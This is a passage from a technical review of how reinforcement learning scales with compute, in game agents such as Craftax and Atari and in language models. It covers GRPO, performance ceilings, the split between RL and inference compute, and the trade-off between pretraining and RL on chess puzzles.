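The largest run still earned 54.0% of the maximum reward on Craftax, up from the previous published record of 20.6%, set in 2024. The earlier agent used PPO, a newer algorithm than A2C, with a transformer as its memory. A2C with more compute and careful tuning therefore beat PPO, but the two agents differed in too many ways to show how much of the gain came from compute.

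According to the fitted scaling laws, the best way to use ten times the compute is to train a network that needs 2.7 times as much arithmetic per frame on 3.7 times as many frames of play. This is why the largest run reached 135 billion frames.

This run used 10^19 FLOP, about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4, so there is plenty of room to scale up, but it is less clear whether the gains would continue. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained a PPO agent for 100 billion steps on a version of Crafter, the game that inspired Craftax. Improvement began to slow at about 10 billion steps, when the agent found a diamond in 35% of episodes. After 100 billion steps, it still struggled to find diamonds and to grow a plant to eat. The slowdown may be partly because the agent's network stayed the same size, whereas Zheng and colleagues enlarged theirs as they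 added compute.

### When the smaller network wins

In Craftax, more compute did not consistently favor the larger of two networks. The larger network did better than the smaller one with 10^14 FLOP, worse with 3×10^14, and better again with 10^15.

Zheng and colleagues think the cause is a quirk of the game. On most levels, the player must defeat at least eight enemies to open the way down. On the first level it is already open, but hard to reach because it lies inside a mountain. The agents first learned to fight, which earns some reward. They then learned to enter the dungeon, which earns more, and stopped fighting. Since the new skill replaced the old one, the agents didn't need a larger network to hold both. The smaller network could also play more frames for the same compute. The agents' success at fighting fell as their success at entering the dungeon rose, which supports this account.

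The researchers connect this to a problem that *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) had described in general terms. The problem arises when improving one skill damages another and the agent's current skill determines what experience it gets.

In a simplified version of their example, an agent should press button 1 in situation A and button 2 in situation B. Some of its parameters apply to only one situation, but one shared parameter makes button 1 more likely in both. Raising it helps in A and hurts in B. Let p_A and p_B be the chances of pressing the right button in each situation, and let a = p_A(1 − p_A) and b = p_B(1 − p_B). The two skills then change at these rates:

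rate of change of p_A = 2a² − ab

rate of change of p_B = 2b² − ab

If p_A is 0.1 and p_B is 0.5, then a is 0.09 and b is 0.25. The rates are −0.006 for A and +0.103 for B, so the agent gets worse in A while it improves in B. Once the agent has almost mastered B, b is close to zero and its performance in A can start to recover, but by then it presses the right button in A so rarely that it hardly ever earns a reward to learn from. Its overall performance stays flat for a long time while training continues to use compute.

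If a teacher showed the agent the right button every time, both skills would improve from the same starting point, at rates of 0.117 and 0.025. The agent would then get useful lessons even when p_A is low.

When Schaul and colleagues increased the number of situations to eight, agents went through several of these plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. Using a separate network for each situation prevented the problem, and so did training on experience from random actions. But separate networks can't share what they learn, and an agent that acts at random in a hard game seldom gets a reward. Interference could matter even more for an agent that learns many unrelated tasks.

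Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law may not fit every environment. They add that a different algorithm might scale differently even in Craftax.

### Atari with 500 times less play

Atari games provide a long record of what better algorithms can do. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned each game from 200 million frames (about 926 hours of play at normal speed). A later benchmark, Atari 100K, allows only 400,000 frames (just under two hours) on each of 26 games. Researchers scale scores so that 0% is random play and 100% is an average human result.

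In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the average human score under this limit. It builds on MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead. MuZero learns its model only from rewards and from its own estimates and plans. EfficientZero also learns to predict its own internal description of the next screen, and that description contains at least a few hundred numbers. It can therefore learn far more from each frame than from the score alone, which partly answers Ord's objection that rewards carry little information.

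*EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports higher scores than the original EfficientZero. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) improves on Dreamer but still reports lower scores than the original EfficientZero.

| Agent | Frames per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 220% | 96% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 400,000 | 194% | 109% |
| Dreamer (2023) | 400,000 | 125% | 49% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 400,000 | 243% | 129% |
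| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 400,000 | 157% | 71% |

EfficientZero trained on 500 times less play than DQN and had a higher median score but a lower mean. The median is the better guide to typical performance, because a few easy games with huge scores can raise the mean.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) measured the longer trend by counting how many frames the best published algorithm needed to reach a fixed score. On Atari, that number halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score. In simulated robot control, it halved every 5 to 24 months for agents given exact positions and every 4 to 9 months for agents given only images.

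Researchers also trained agents on much more play. The most frames used per game rose from 200 million to 90 billion, or nearly 48 years of play. Record scores grew about twice as fast with no limit on frames as with a limit of 200 million. Dorner takes this to mean that about half the progress came from more experience, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute. Some of the progress came only from tuning. Two of the best low-data results of 2019 came from essentially the same algorithm as Rainbow, a 2017 successor to DQN, with different settings.

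### Paying for experience with compute

Dorner could not separate algorithms from compute within that second half, because researchers often reduce the experience an agent needs by using more compute, either to train larger networks or to reuse each frame more often. BBF, the agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), uses both methods and roughly matches DQN with 500 times less play and no planning.

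DQN plays 50 million steps of four frames each and updates its network once every four steps, for 12.5 million updates in total. BBF plays 100,000 steps but updates eight times per step, for 800,000 updates. BBF therefore plays 1/500 as many steps as DQN but makes about 1/16 as many updates. Its network is also much larger, with 15 layers at four times the usual width, compared with DQN's five narrower layers. If a BBF update takes more than about 16 times as much arithmetic as a DQN update, BBF used more compute in total.

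More updates and a larger network alone wouldn't have been enough. Agents that train repeatedly on little experience tend to fit their earliest experience too closely, so BBF periodically moves its parameters part or all of the way back to random values. When Schwarzer and colleagues widened the network of BBF's predecessor, which used gentler resets, performance collapsed. BBF improved as its network widened, up to about four times the usual width. One of its designers wrote in *From "Bigger, Better, Faster" to "Smaller, Sparser, Stranger"* that the team arrived at this design through experiments, not theory.

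Better algorithms can also save compute without using more experience. BBF performs about as well as EfficientZero after the same two hours of play, but uses at most a quarter of the GPU time.

More recently, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) compared two ways of adding compute to BBF. The starting version made two updates per step and scored 0.84, on a scale where 1 is average human performance. Making the network five times wider took 14 times as much GPU time and lowered the score to 0.72. Training five ordinary networks and averaging their estimates took 8 times as much GPU time and raised the score to 0.96.

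Feigenbaum and colleagues did not re-tune the wide network, so its result may understate how much width helps. Extra updates may improve scores with less compute than either approach. In Schwarzer and colleagues' tests, ordinary BBF scored above 1 with eight updates per step instead of two. The scores come from different experiments, but they suggest that how researchers use extra compute can matter more than how much they use.

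### Why larger networks did worse

Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced much of the trouble with larger networks to the connection between the network's two parts. In an Atari network, the first part turns the screen into a grid of visual features, and the second uses those features to estimate the value of each action. The usual design gives every position in the grid its own weights into the second part, so with an 11 by 11 grid, each feature has 121 separate sets of weights.

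Widening only this connection hurt performance about as much as widening the whole network. Many neurons in the second part became inactive, and the network's choices depended on irrelevant parts of the background. Sokar and Castro then averaged each feature over the whole grid before passing it on, which replaced the 121 sets of weights with one. With this change, wider networks performed much better and needed less compute than unmodified networks of the same width. Sokar and Castro tested networks up to eight times the normal width on 20 Atari games, with 200 million frames of play each. The averaging also helped across a full set of 60 games.

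This makes it harder to test whether compute or algorithms are the limit, because the same extra compute did harm with the old design but could help with the new one. A measurement of how much compute helps applies only to the design tested, and a poor result from scaling may just mean that the design is bad.

### Compute for each decision

Agents can also use more compute each time they act. AlphaZero does this by searching through more moves, and Jones found that this search can partly replace training. With ten times the training compute, a Hex agent could search about 15 times less during play and remain equally strong.

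Most other agents use a fixed amount of compute for every decision, and the usual way to increase it is to add parameters. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) separated compute from parameter count by running the same small block of a network several times before each action, so that more repetitions added compute but no parameters.

On some tasks, an agent with too little compute per decision provably does arbitrarily worse than one with more. In other cases, the limited agent provably matches the one with more compute on every training task but fails on longer tasks. The proofs do not show that such tasks are common.

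The experiments covered 31 tasks. In one, a version of the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a switch also flips its neighbours, and the agent must produce a target pattern on a four-by-five grid. An agent that ran its block ten times solved 72% of the training puzzles. An ordinary network with a similar number of parameters solved 2%, and a much deeper network solved 0.3%, despite having about five times the parameters and using twice the compute. On some of the harder tasks, going from one repetition to ten raised performance as much as tenfold, although in the puzzle tasks the gains often peaked at five.

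Ghugare and colleagues also tested whether the extra compute worked by helping agents find better experience. In a box-moving game, they trained an agent with five repetitions only on experience collected by an agent with one. The five-repetition agent played far better. The experience already contained nearly everything needed to play well, but the one-repetition agent had too little compute per decision to use it.

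Compute alone did not explain the gains, however. The successful block has gates that control how much of its earlier result it keeps on each repetition. Agents that used an ungated block, repeated the same number of times, did not get the same benefit.

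## Does more compute keep improving language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Language models keep improving as developers put more compute into RL, but each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute. In the longest published experiment, performance was levelling off. The level it approaches depends on the training method, the size of the model and the problems used in training.

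### Learning from a group of answers

Most open-source RL for language models uses some version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method behind DeepSeek's R1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 16, and an automatic check gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training rule then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − r̄) / s

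Here r_i is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage replaces the reward R in the simple rule for the grid game. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, so the model also learns from its wrong answers.

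When reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because all the advantages are zero. Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time. A group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of including at least one correct answer, and the compute spent on the other 85% of groups is wasted. With 512 answers, the chance rises to 99%.

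All the tokens in an answer also share the same advantage, so if a correct answer includes a long detour, the update reinforces the detour as much as the step that solved the problem.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring how performance grows with RL compute. (A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.) In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters practised on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 48 problems with 16 answers each. After every 100 updates, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems they had held back from training and recorded the share of its answers that were correct. That share, R, followed this curve:

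R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, and R0 is the starting performance. A is the ceiling that performance approaches as training continues. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half followed the prediction closely. The run was huge for a published experiment, but not for a leading developer. DeepSeek had used the same number of GPU-hours, on older chips, for the RL stage of R1-Zero, which was only 3.75% of the compute it had used for pretraining.

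The predicted ceiling depends heavily on the formula. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, in which the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks by the same proportion with each doubling of compute. A power law fitted to the first half of the long run predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When Khatri and colleagues left out more of the early training, the power law's predicted ceiling fell to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run leveled off near 0.65.

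### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues then changed one part of the training method at a time. Some changes raised the ceiling, A, while others mainly helped the model approach the same ceiling with less compute.

Two of the changes that raised the ceiling concern a ratio in the training rule. By the time the model learns from an answer, earlier updates have changed its parameters a little. The rule corrects for this by weighting each token by its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Under DAPO, a common version of the rule, the model stops learning from a token once this ratio has moved too far. CISPO, another version, limits the token's weight, but the model still learns from it. Switching from DAPO to CISPO raised the ceiling by a large margin.

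The other change was to calculate the network's final layer with more precise, 32-bit numbers. The chips that generate answers run different software from the chips that update the model, so the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio. The extra precision reduced these errors, and the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

Better scheduling gave the clearest gain in speed. In the usual set-up, some chips sit idle until others finish, as Morrison and colleagues found with Olmo 3. Khatri and colleagues kept the chips that write answers running continuously, switching them to the newest version of the model even in the middle of an answer. The model then approached almost the same performance ceiling with much less compute.

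Whether a choice changes the ceiling or only the speed can depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Undoing any one choice hardly changed the ceiling. Without the 32-bit fix, the 8-billion-parameter model still reached about the same level, though a larger model did worse. Going back to DAPO also left the ceiling about the same but slowed progress towards it. So the 32-bit fix, which accounted for the earlier rise from 0.52 to 0.61, mattered most in a recipe that was otherwise fragile.

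The figure of 0.52 is also an extrapolation. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so nobody observed it level off there in a long run. Three repeats of ScaleRL, the stable recipe, suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 on each ceiling. That is much smaller than the gap between 0.52 and 0.61, but the repeats did not test the starting recipe.

### When more compute stops helping

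Despite these doubts, the two ceilings are useful for showing what a ceiling would mean for the choice between compute and algorithms. Suppose two recipes both start at R0 = 0.20, with B = 1 and the same Cmid, and differ only in their ceilings:

| RL compute | Ceiling 0.52 | Ceiling 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × Cmid | 0.229 | 0.237 |
| 1 × Cmid | 0.360 | 0.405 |
| 3.6 × Cmid | 0.450 | 0.521 |
| 10 × Cmid | 0.491 | 0.573 |
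| 100 × Cmid | 0.517 | 0.606 |

The recipe with the ceiling of 0.61 passes 0.52 when

0.20 + 0.41 / (1 + Cmid/C) = 0.52

which gives C ≈ 3.6 × Cmid. The other recipe never passes 0.52, even with all the computers in the world. (With B = 2, which is closer to the values Khatri and colleagues measured for their best recipes, the crossing comes at 1.9 times Cmid.)

The table also lets us test whether compute or the algorithm is the limit, by comparing the gain from ten times the compute with the gain from a better algorithm. A developer who has used a tenth of Cmid on the weaker recipe would gain 0.131 from ten times the compute and 0.008 from the better recipe. At ten times Cmid, the same developer would gain 0.026 from the compute and 0.082 from the recipe. The two gains are equal at about 3.1 times Cmid. For the same two recipes, the limit therefore shifts from compute to the algorithm as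 training continues.

More compute can substitute for a faster recipe, but extra training on the same recipe cannot substitute for a higher ceiling. The curve depends on compute only through the ratio C/Cmid, so an algorithm that halves Cmid has the same effect as doubling the compute, and a developer can choose whichever is cheaper.

But each ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems, and developers can raise it by using compute differently. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Its ceiling was far higher, and it overtook the small model with a sixth of the RL compute, though its pretraining had taken more compute. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches. A developer who tested these changes only in short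 runs would have rejected some of them.

### How real is the ceiling?

Most experiments end long before the curve flattens, and the early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. For instance, most of the RL runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) end before the curve levels off. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) uses the formula only as "a reading device rather than a universal law".

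In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared an S-shaped curve with a straight line. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted both shapes to the first 200 updates of each run, where the two were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to update 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

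The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line and showed little sign of a ceiling. The copy trained on both mathematics and coding levelled off and fell further and further below the line. Both started from the same model and used the same training method, so the difference came from the training problems or from chance. The forecasts worked well on mathematics tests but were less reliable on coding and planning, which makes it hard to forecast a general agent's performance from its results in one domain.

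Developers' own reports also describe steady gains. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that accuracy on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL updates, and that accuracy on unseen tasks rose smoothly. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the coding company Cursor, reports that the model received 20 times as much RL as the previous version, on the same pretrained model, and that training after pretraining took more compute than pretraining itself. The model's score on Cursor's internal coding tests was still rising.

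Both reports suggest that, with good methods and enough varied problems, the ceiling can be further away than the experiments on a small model imply. Neither rules out a ceiling, however. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the gains must eventually slow, and a company is more likely to publish a graph that is still going up.

Whether a model is still improving can also depend on the measure. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that RL often made a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, however, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, one of their models improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

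### Ten thousand times the compute

Developers can also use more compute when the model answers (inference compute), mainly by letting it write longer reasoning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord concluded that using 10,000 times more RL training compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times more inference compute.

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Each graph covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute.

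Ord checked this against a later OpenAI graph, in which a 10,000-fold increase in compute across the training of o1 and its successor o3 raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%. He also compared the finished models and found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which OpenAI had trained with about ten times as much RL. This is what the rule predicts. His comparison of o3 with GPT-5 is weaker evidence, because it fits the rule only if GPT-5 was trained with ten times as much RL as o3, and OpenAI has not published that figure.

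The figure of 10,000 is a round number. For the climb from 20% to 80%, a straight line through Ord's readings from the o1 graph gives a factor of about 4,300, and one through the o3 readings gives about 7,400. Small changes in the slope change the estimate a lot because the slope determines how many tenfold increases in compute are needed. If the RL line were twice as steep, the climb would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000.

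Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Ord took that to be worth about 1,000 times more inference compute, and so about a million times more RL compute. This step is even more uncertain. In Jones's study of Hex, one of Ord's sources, ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the search. At that rate, 100 times the training compute would be worth 225 times the inference compute, or about 50,000 times the RL compute.

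Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first, because developers had used so little RL. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, which xAI's launch presentation suggested was already the case for Grok 4, ten times as much RL multiplies the total by 5.5, because only the RL half grows. A million times as much would require a million data centres the size of the one that housed Grok 4's 200,000 chips. Ord expected "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling" to come after perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5.

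Cursor's later result is consistent with Ord's argument. He argued that further gains would be expensive, but by his rule 20 times more RL compute should still be worth as much as 4.5 times more inference compute. Cursor found the gains worth paying for after RL had used more compute than pretraining, at least with the model it used.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, and that for tasks a model can already solve, adding inference compute is often more efficient than adding RL compute. But it points out that RL also lets models do some tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference compute.

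Epoch AI's main objection is that the evidence is thin. The o1 graphs have few data points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' results, ScaleRL's line is more than twice as steep as GRPO's. That comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it can't be used to correct Ord's figure, but doubling the slope would reduce that figure from 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the total, and that better and more varied tasks have probably improved the returns since then.

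Epoch AI adds that the inference compute needed for a given level of ability soon gets cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Across tasks, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed ability falls five- to tenfold a year. So even if Ord is right about the exchange rate, users would pay the higher price for less time than that rate implies.

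RL's curve gets flatter if learning becomes less efficient as training goes on, which happens when the model's answers get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. The low information content of pass/fail rewards can't by itself explain a flatter curve. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve would move to the right but keep its slope.

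Developers have some control over how long a model reasons. Khatri and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens and prompted it to answer. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning, and on some tests the model learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens before its answers began to lengthen again. The slope in OpenAI's graphs may therefore partly reflect how OpenAI trained its models in 2024 and 2025, rather than a general property of RL.

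### More problems or more attempts?

A developer with a fixed amount of compute also has to decide how to divide it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, wrote the budget as

C = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

where C is the total number of attempts. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare different divisions on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

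The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget. If each update uses 32 problems, 8 attempts at each makes 256 attempts per update, while 512 at each makes 16,384, so the same budget allows only a 64th as many updates. With little compute, 8 attempts per problem worked better because the model could update often. But progress soon levelled off, and with more compute, more attempts per problem gave better results.

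If developers find that 8 attempts per problem work best in a small run, then keep that number and train for longer, they will see a plateau. They may conclude that more compute doesn't help, even though part of the plateau comes from how they divided the compute. Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts, but they kept the total batch size fixed and tested a much narrower range.

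Larger groups also eventually stopped helping. On 6,000 problems that the model could already solve 30–60% of the time, the best number of attempts per problem levelled off at about 512, and even 2,048 brought no further gain. With only 500 problems, it levelled off at 256, and at 512 the model began to overfit, doing worse on problems it hadn't practised. Beyond that point, the developer needs more problems before more compute can be useful.

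On hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best groups of attempts were smaller. Very large groups used much of the budget on problems that the model still couldn't solve, and it did better by updating more often on the few where it had begun to succeed. Extra attempts mostly made the model more reliable on the easier problems, while on the hard ones they helped it solve problems it had never solved before.

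Making more attempts per problem also reduced interference between problems. With 8 attempts per problem, the model improved on some problems at the expense of others, and it ended up failing nearly every time on a few that it had often solved before training. With 128 attempts and the same total compute, it improved more evenly. Schaul and colleagues had described similar interference between skills in agents that learn from scratch, but here it occurred within mathematics alone. In another experiment, a model that practised only problems it had failed 128 times in a row became much worse at easier ones. Making half of the practice problems easy largely prevented this and only slightly reduced performance on the hard ones.

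### When a second network is worth its compute

GRPO scores each answer only by comparing it with the other answers in its group. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the likely reward from any point in an answer. If the estimate jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 after a step, that step was probably good. The critic can therefore give credit to individual steps, but training it takes compute, and errors in its estimates can reinforce the wrong steps.

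*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without a critic in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Critics helped mainly when compute was scarce. In one set of experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Training with a critic and 128 attempts per update worked as well as GRPO, which has no critic, with 512 attempts, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods performed equally well, and GRPO used 18–29% less compute.

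A formula from the paper explains why the better method changes. It estimates how closely an update points in the best direction for improving the model:

closeness ≈ c / √(1 + ν/b)

Here b is the number of attempts per update, ν measures how noisy the method's estimates are, and c is how close the method would get to a perfect update, which scores 1, with unlimited attempts. A critic usually lowers the noise, but its errors lower c.

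As an invented example, suppose c is 0.8 and ν is 100 with a critic, and c is 1 and ν is 1,000 without one. With 100 attempts, the update scores 0.57 with the critic and 0.30 without it. With 10,000 attempts, it scores 0.80 with the critic and 0.95 without it. The two methods score the same at 1,500 attempts, and beyond that the method without a critic scores higher, because more attempts average out the noise but don't correct the critic's errors.

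Longer tasks moved this crossover to larger batches. In a simulated pendulum-balancing task with episodes of 5 actions, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to beat a method that relied heavily on its critic. It needed 256 attempts for episodes of 25 actions and 65,536 for episodes of 200. Wei and colleagues also measured the noise directly and found that when episodes became 40 times longer, it rose 41-fold in the pendulum task and 28-fold in a harder simulated running-robot task. This is close to the proportional growth that Cotra's formula assumed for the effective horizon, though these are small control tasks.

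In the language-model experiments, Wei and colleagues tested only one model on terminal tasks and trained it only once with each setting. They also gave the critics information that the model could not see, such as the reference solution to a mathematics problem or the hidden tests for a terminal task. Developers often have such information for practice problems, but they would have no solution to give a critic for open-ended research.

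If the pattern holds, critics could matter more for a general agent than for a model that answers short mathematics questions. An agent whose attempts run to millions of tokens might need very large batches to train well without a critic. Even on a very large computer, its training could therefore stay in the range where a better algorithm saves the most compute.

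## How much reinforcement learning can pretraining on human data replace?

Every language model in those experiments was pretrained on human text. Without pretraining, most of them would never have earned a reward. Pretraining doesn't remove the need for RL, though. In a study of small chess models, the best share of compute to spend on RL grew with the total compute budget. Some prominent researchers reject pretraining on human data altogether and plan to train agents without it.

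### What a head start is worth

To solve a chess puzzle, a player must find the one correct sequence of moves. Suppose a model writes each move as four tokens (the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for special cases such as check) from a vocabulary of 81. It earns a reward only if it finds all three moves of the solution. With random parameters, it has about one chance in 8×10^22 of writing the right 12 tokens.

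If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Even if each failed attempt ended after one move, a model with 50 million parameters would use about 3×10^31 FLOP before its first reward. That is more than 60,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. Pretraining the same model on 10 billion tokens of human games takes 3×10^18 FLOP. If the pretrained model then finds each right move 40% of the time, it solves the whole puzzle 6.4% of the time, or about once in 16 attempts.

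Programmers can also make rewards attainable without human games, by building the rules of chess into the environment. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a program that picks among them at random solves the puzzle about once in 27,000 attempts. Most of the saving therefore comes from knowing the rules. AlphaZero could learn chess from random parameters because it considered only legal moves and played against itself, so even its first games had results it could learn from.

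The pretrained model is still 12 times as likely as the random legal player to find each move. That makes it about 1,700 (12^3) times as likely to find a sequence of three moves, and about 3 million (12^6) times as likely to find a sequence of six. When the reward depends on getting every step right, the advantage from pretraining grows exponentially with the length of the task.

The saving shrinks once the model succeeds fairly often. Raising its success rate from 6.4% to 12.8% only halves the average number of attempts needed to get a correct answer. Methods such as GRPO also need a mix of right and wrong answers to the same problem. With eight attempts per puzzle, the random legal player produces such a mix on about one puzzle in 3,400, and the pretrained model on about four in ten.

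### Splitting a budget between the two stages

Shen, Li and colleagues used puzzles of this kind in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* to measure how pretraining and RL trade off. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of games that people played on the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on sample lines of reasoning, written as chess moves instead of words, and trained them with RL. The main RL experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL across four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

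When the total compute budget was small, stopping pretraining early to start RL gave worse results, because the extra RL didn't make up for the weaker starting model. As the budget grew, the best runs spent a larger share of it on RL, from 5% up to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

Shen and colleagues summarised the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log10 C − 20)

R is the share of fairly hard puzzles that the model solves in one attempt, and C is the RL compute in FLOP. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in human games it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The first term is the score after 10^20 FLOP of RL, and the second adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each tenfold change in RL compute.

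Pretraining therefore helps in two ways. A lower loss raises the first term, which the researchers fitted as

f(L) = 0.031 + 130 · e^(−12.85 L)

Pretraining on ten times as many tokens also adds about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Using ten times as many parameters adds only about one point, and that estimate is less certain. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that extra mathematical data increased the gain from RL while a larger model did not.

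The formula can show how much RL better pretraining replaces. After 10^20 FLOP of RL, it predicts that a model with a loss of 0.50 will solve 24.2% of the puzzles and a model with a loss of 0.48 will solve 30.3%. If, for illustration, ten times the RL compute added 5 percentage points, the model with the higher loss would need about 17 times as much RL compute to catch up.

It might never catch up, because the RL line must eventually flatten. Only the 20-million-parameter models were small enough to train for long enough to estimate a ceiling. Across ten of these models, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles, and it was higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The models were all the same size, so the difference came from pretraining, and more RL on the weaker models apparently could not make up for it.

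### How far the chess results carry

The researchers used the formula to find the best split for budgets up to 10^21 FLOP. RL's ideal share was about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model did. These percentages come from the fitted formula, not from direct tests of each split. The predicted score also changes little near the best split, so the rising trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

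The formula was less accurate for models larger than those used to fit it. When Shen and colleagues left out one of the three smaller sizes and predicted its results from the others, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. When they left out the largest size, the error was 4.8 points. Training Grok 4 used about 500,000 times as much compute as the largest budget in their search, so 28% is not a reliable guide for a leading developer.

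Chess may also exaggerate what pretraining can do. Part of the pretraining loss comes from having too little data. Using ten times as much data reduced that part by nearly 80% in the chess models, but the estimated reduction for language is only about half. A language developer would therefore have to add more text to get the same proportional improvement.

By Epoch AI's utilisation estimates, RL that used 28% of the FLOP would take 47–74% of the chip time, so a developer who pays for chips by the hour would probably do best with less RL than the formula recommends.

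The results of a smaller experiment in mathematics had the same basic pattern. Researchers pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions during training. They gave each version the same fine-tuning and then RL on 24,900 problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and those with more pretraining tokens improved faster. The experiment used only one model size and one pretraining run, so it could not show whether the best split between pretraining and RL changes as models grow.

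Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar test on a coding model with 30 billion parameters. The company trained three versions with different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by identical RL. Versions with lower loss again earned higher reward. Three versions are too few to fit a formula, but the link held in a much larger model and on tasks where an agent edits real software.

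### RL's growing share in released models

Developers publish few figures on how they divide compute, but the ones available show RL's share growing quickly:

| Model | RL compute |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pretraining compute |
| OpenAI o3 | About 10 times as much as o1, share of total unknown |
| Grok 4 | About equal to pretraining, judging by xAI's launch presentation |
| Composer 1.5 | All post-training together exceeded pretraining |

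The post-training figure for Composer 1.5 may include work other than RL. RL probably made up most of the total after Cursor increased it 20-fold on the same pretrained model, but Cursor did not disclose RL's share.

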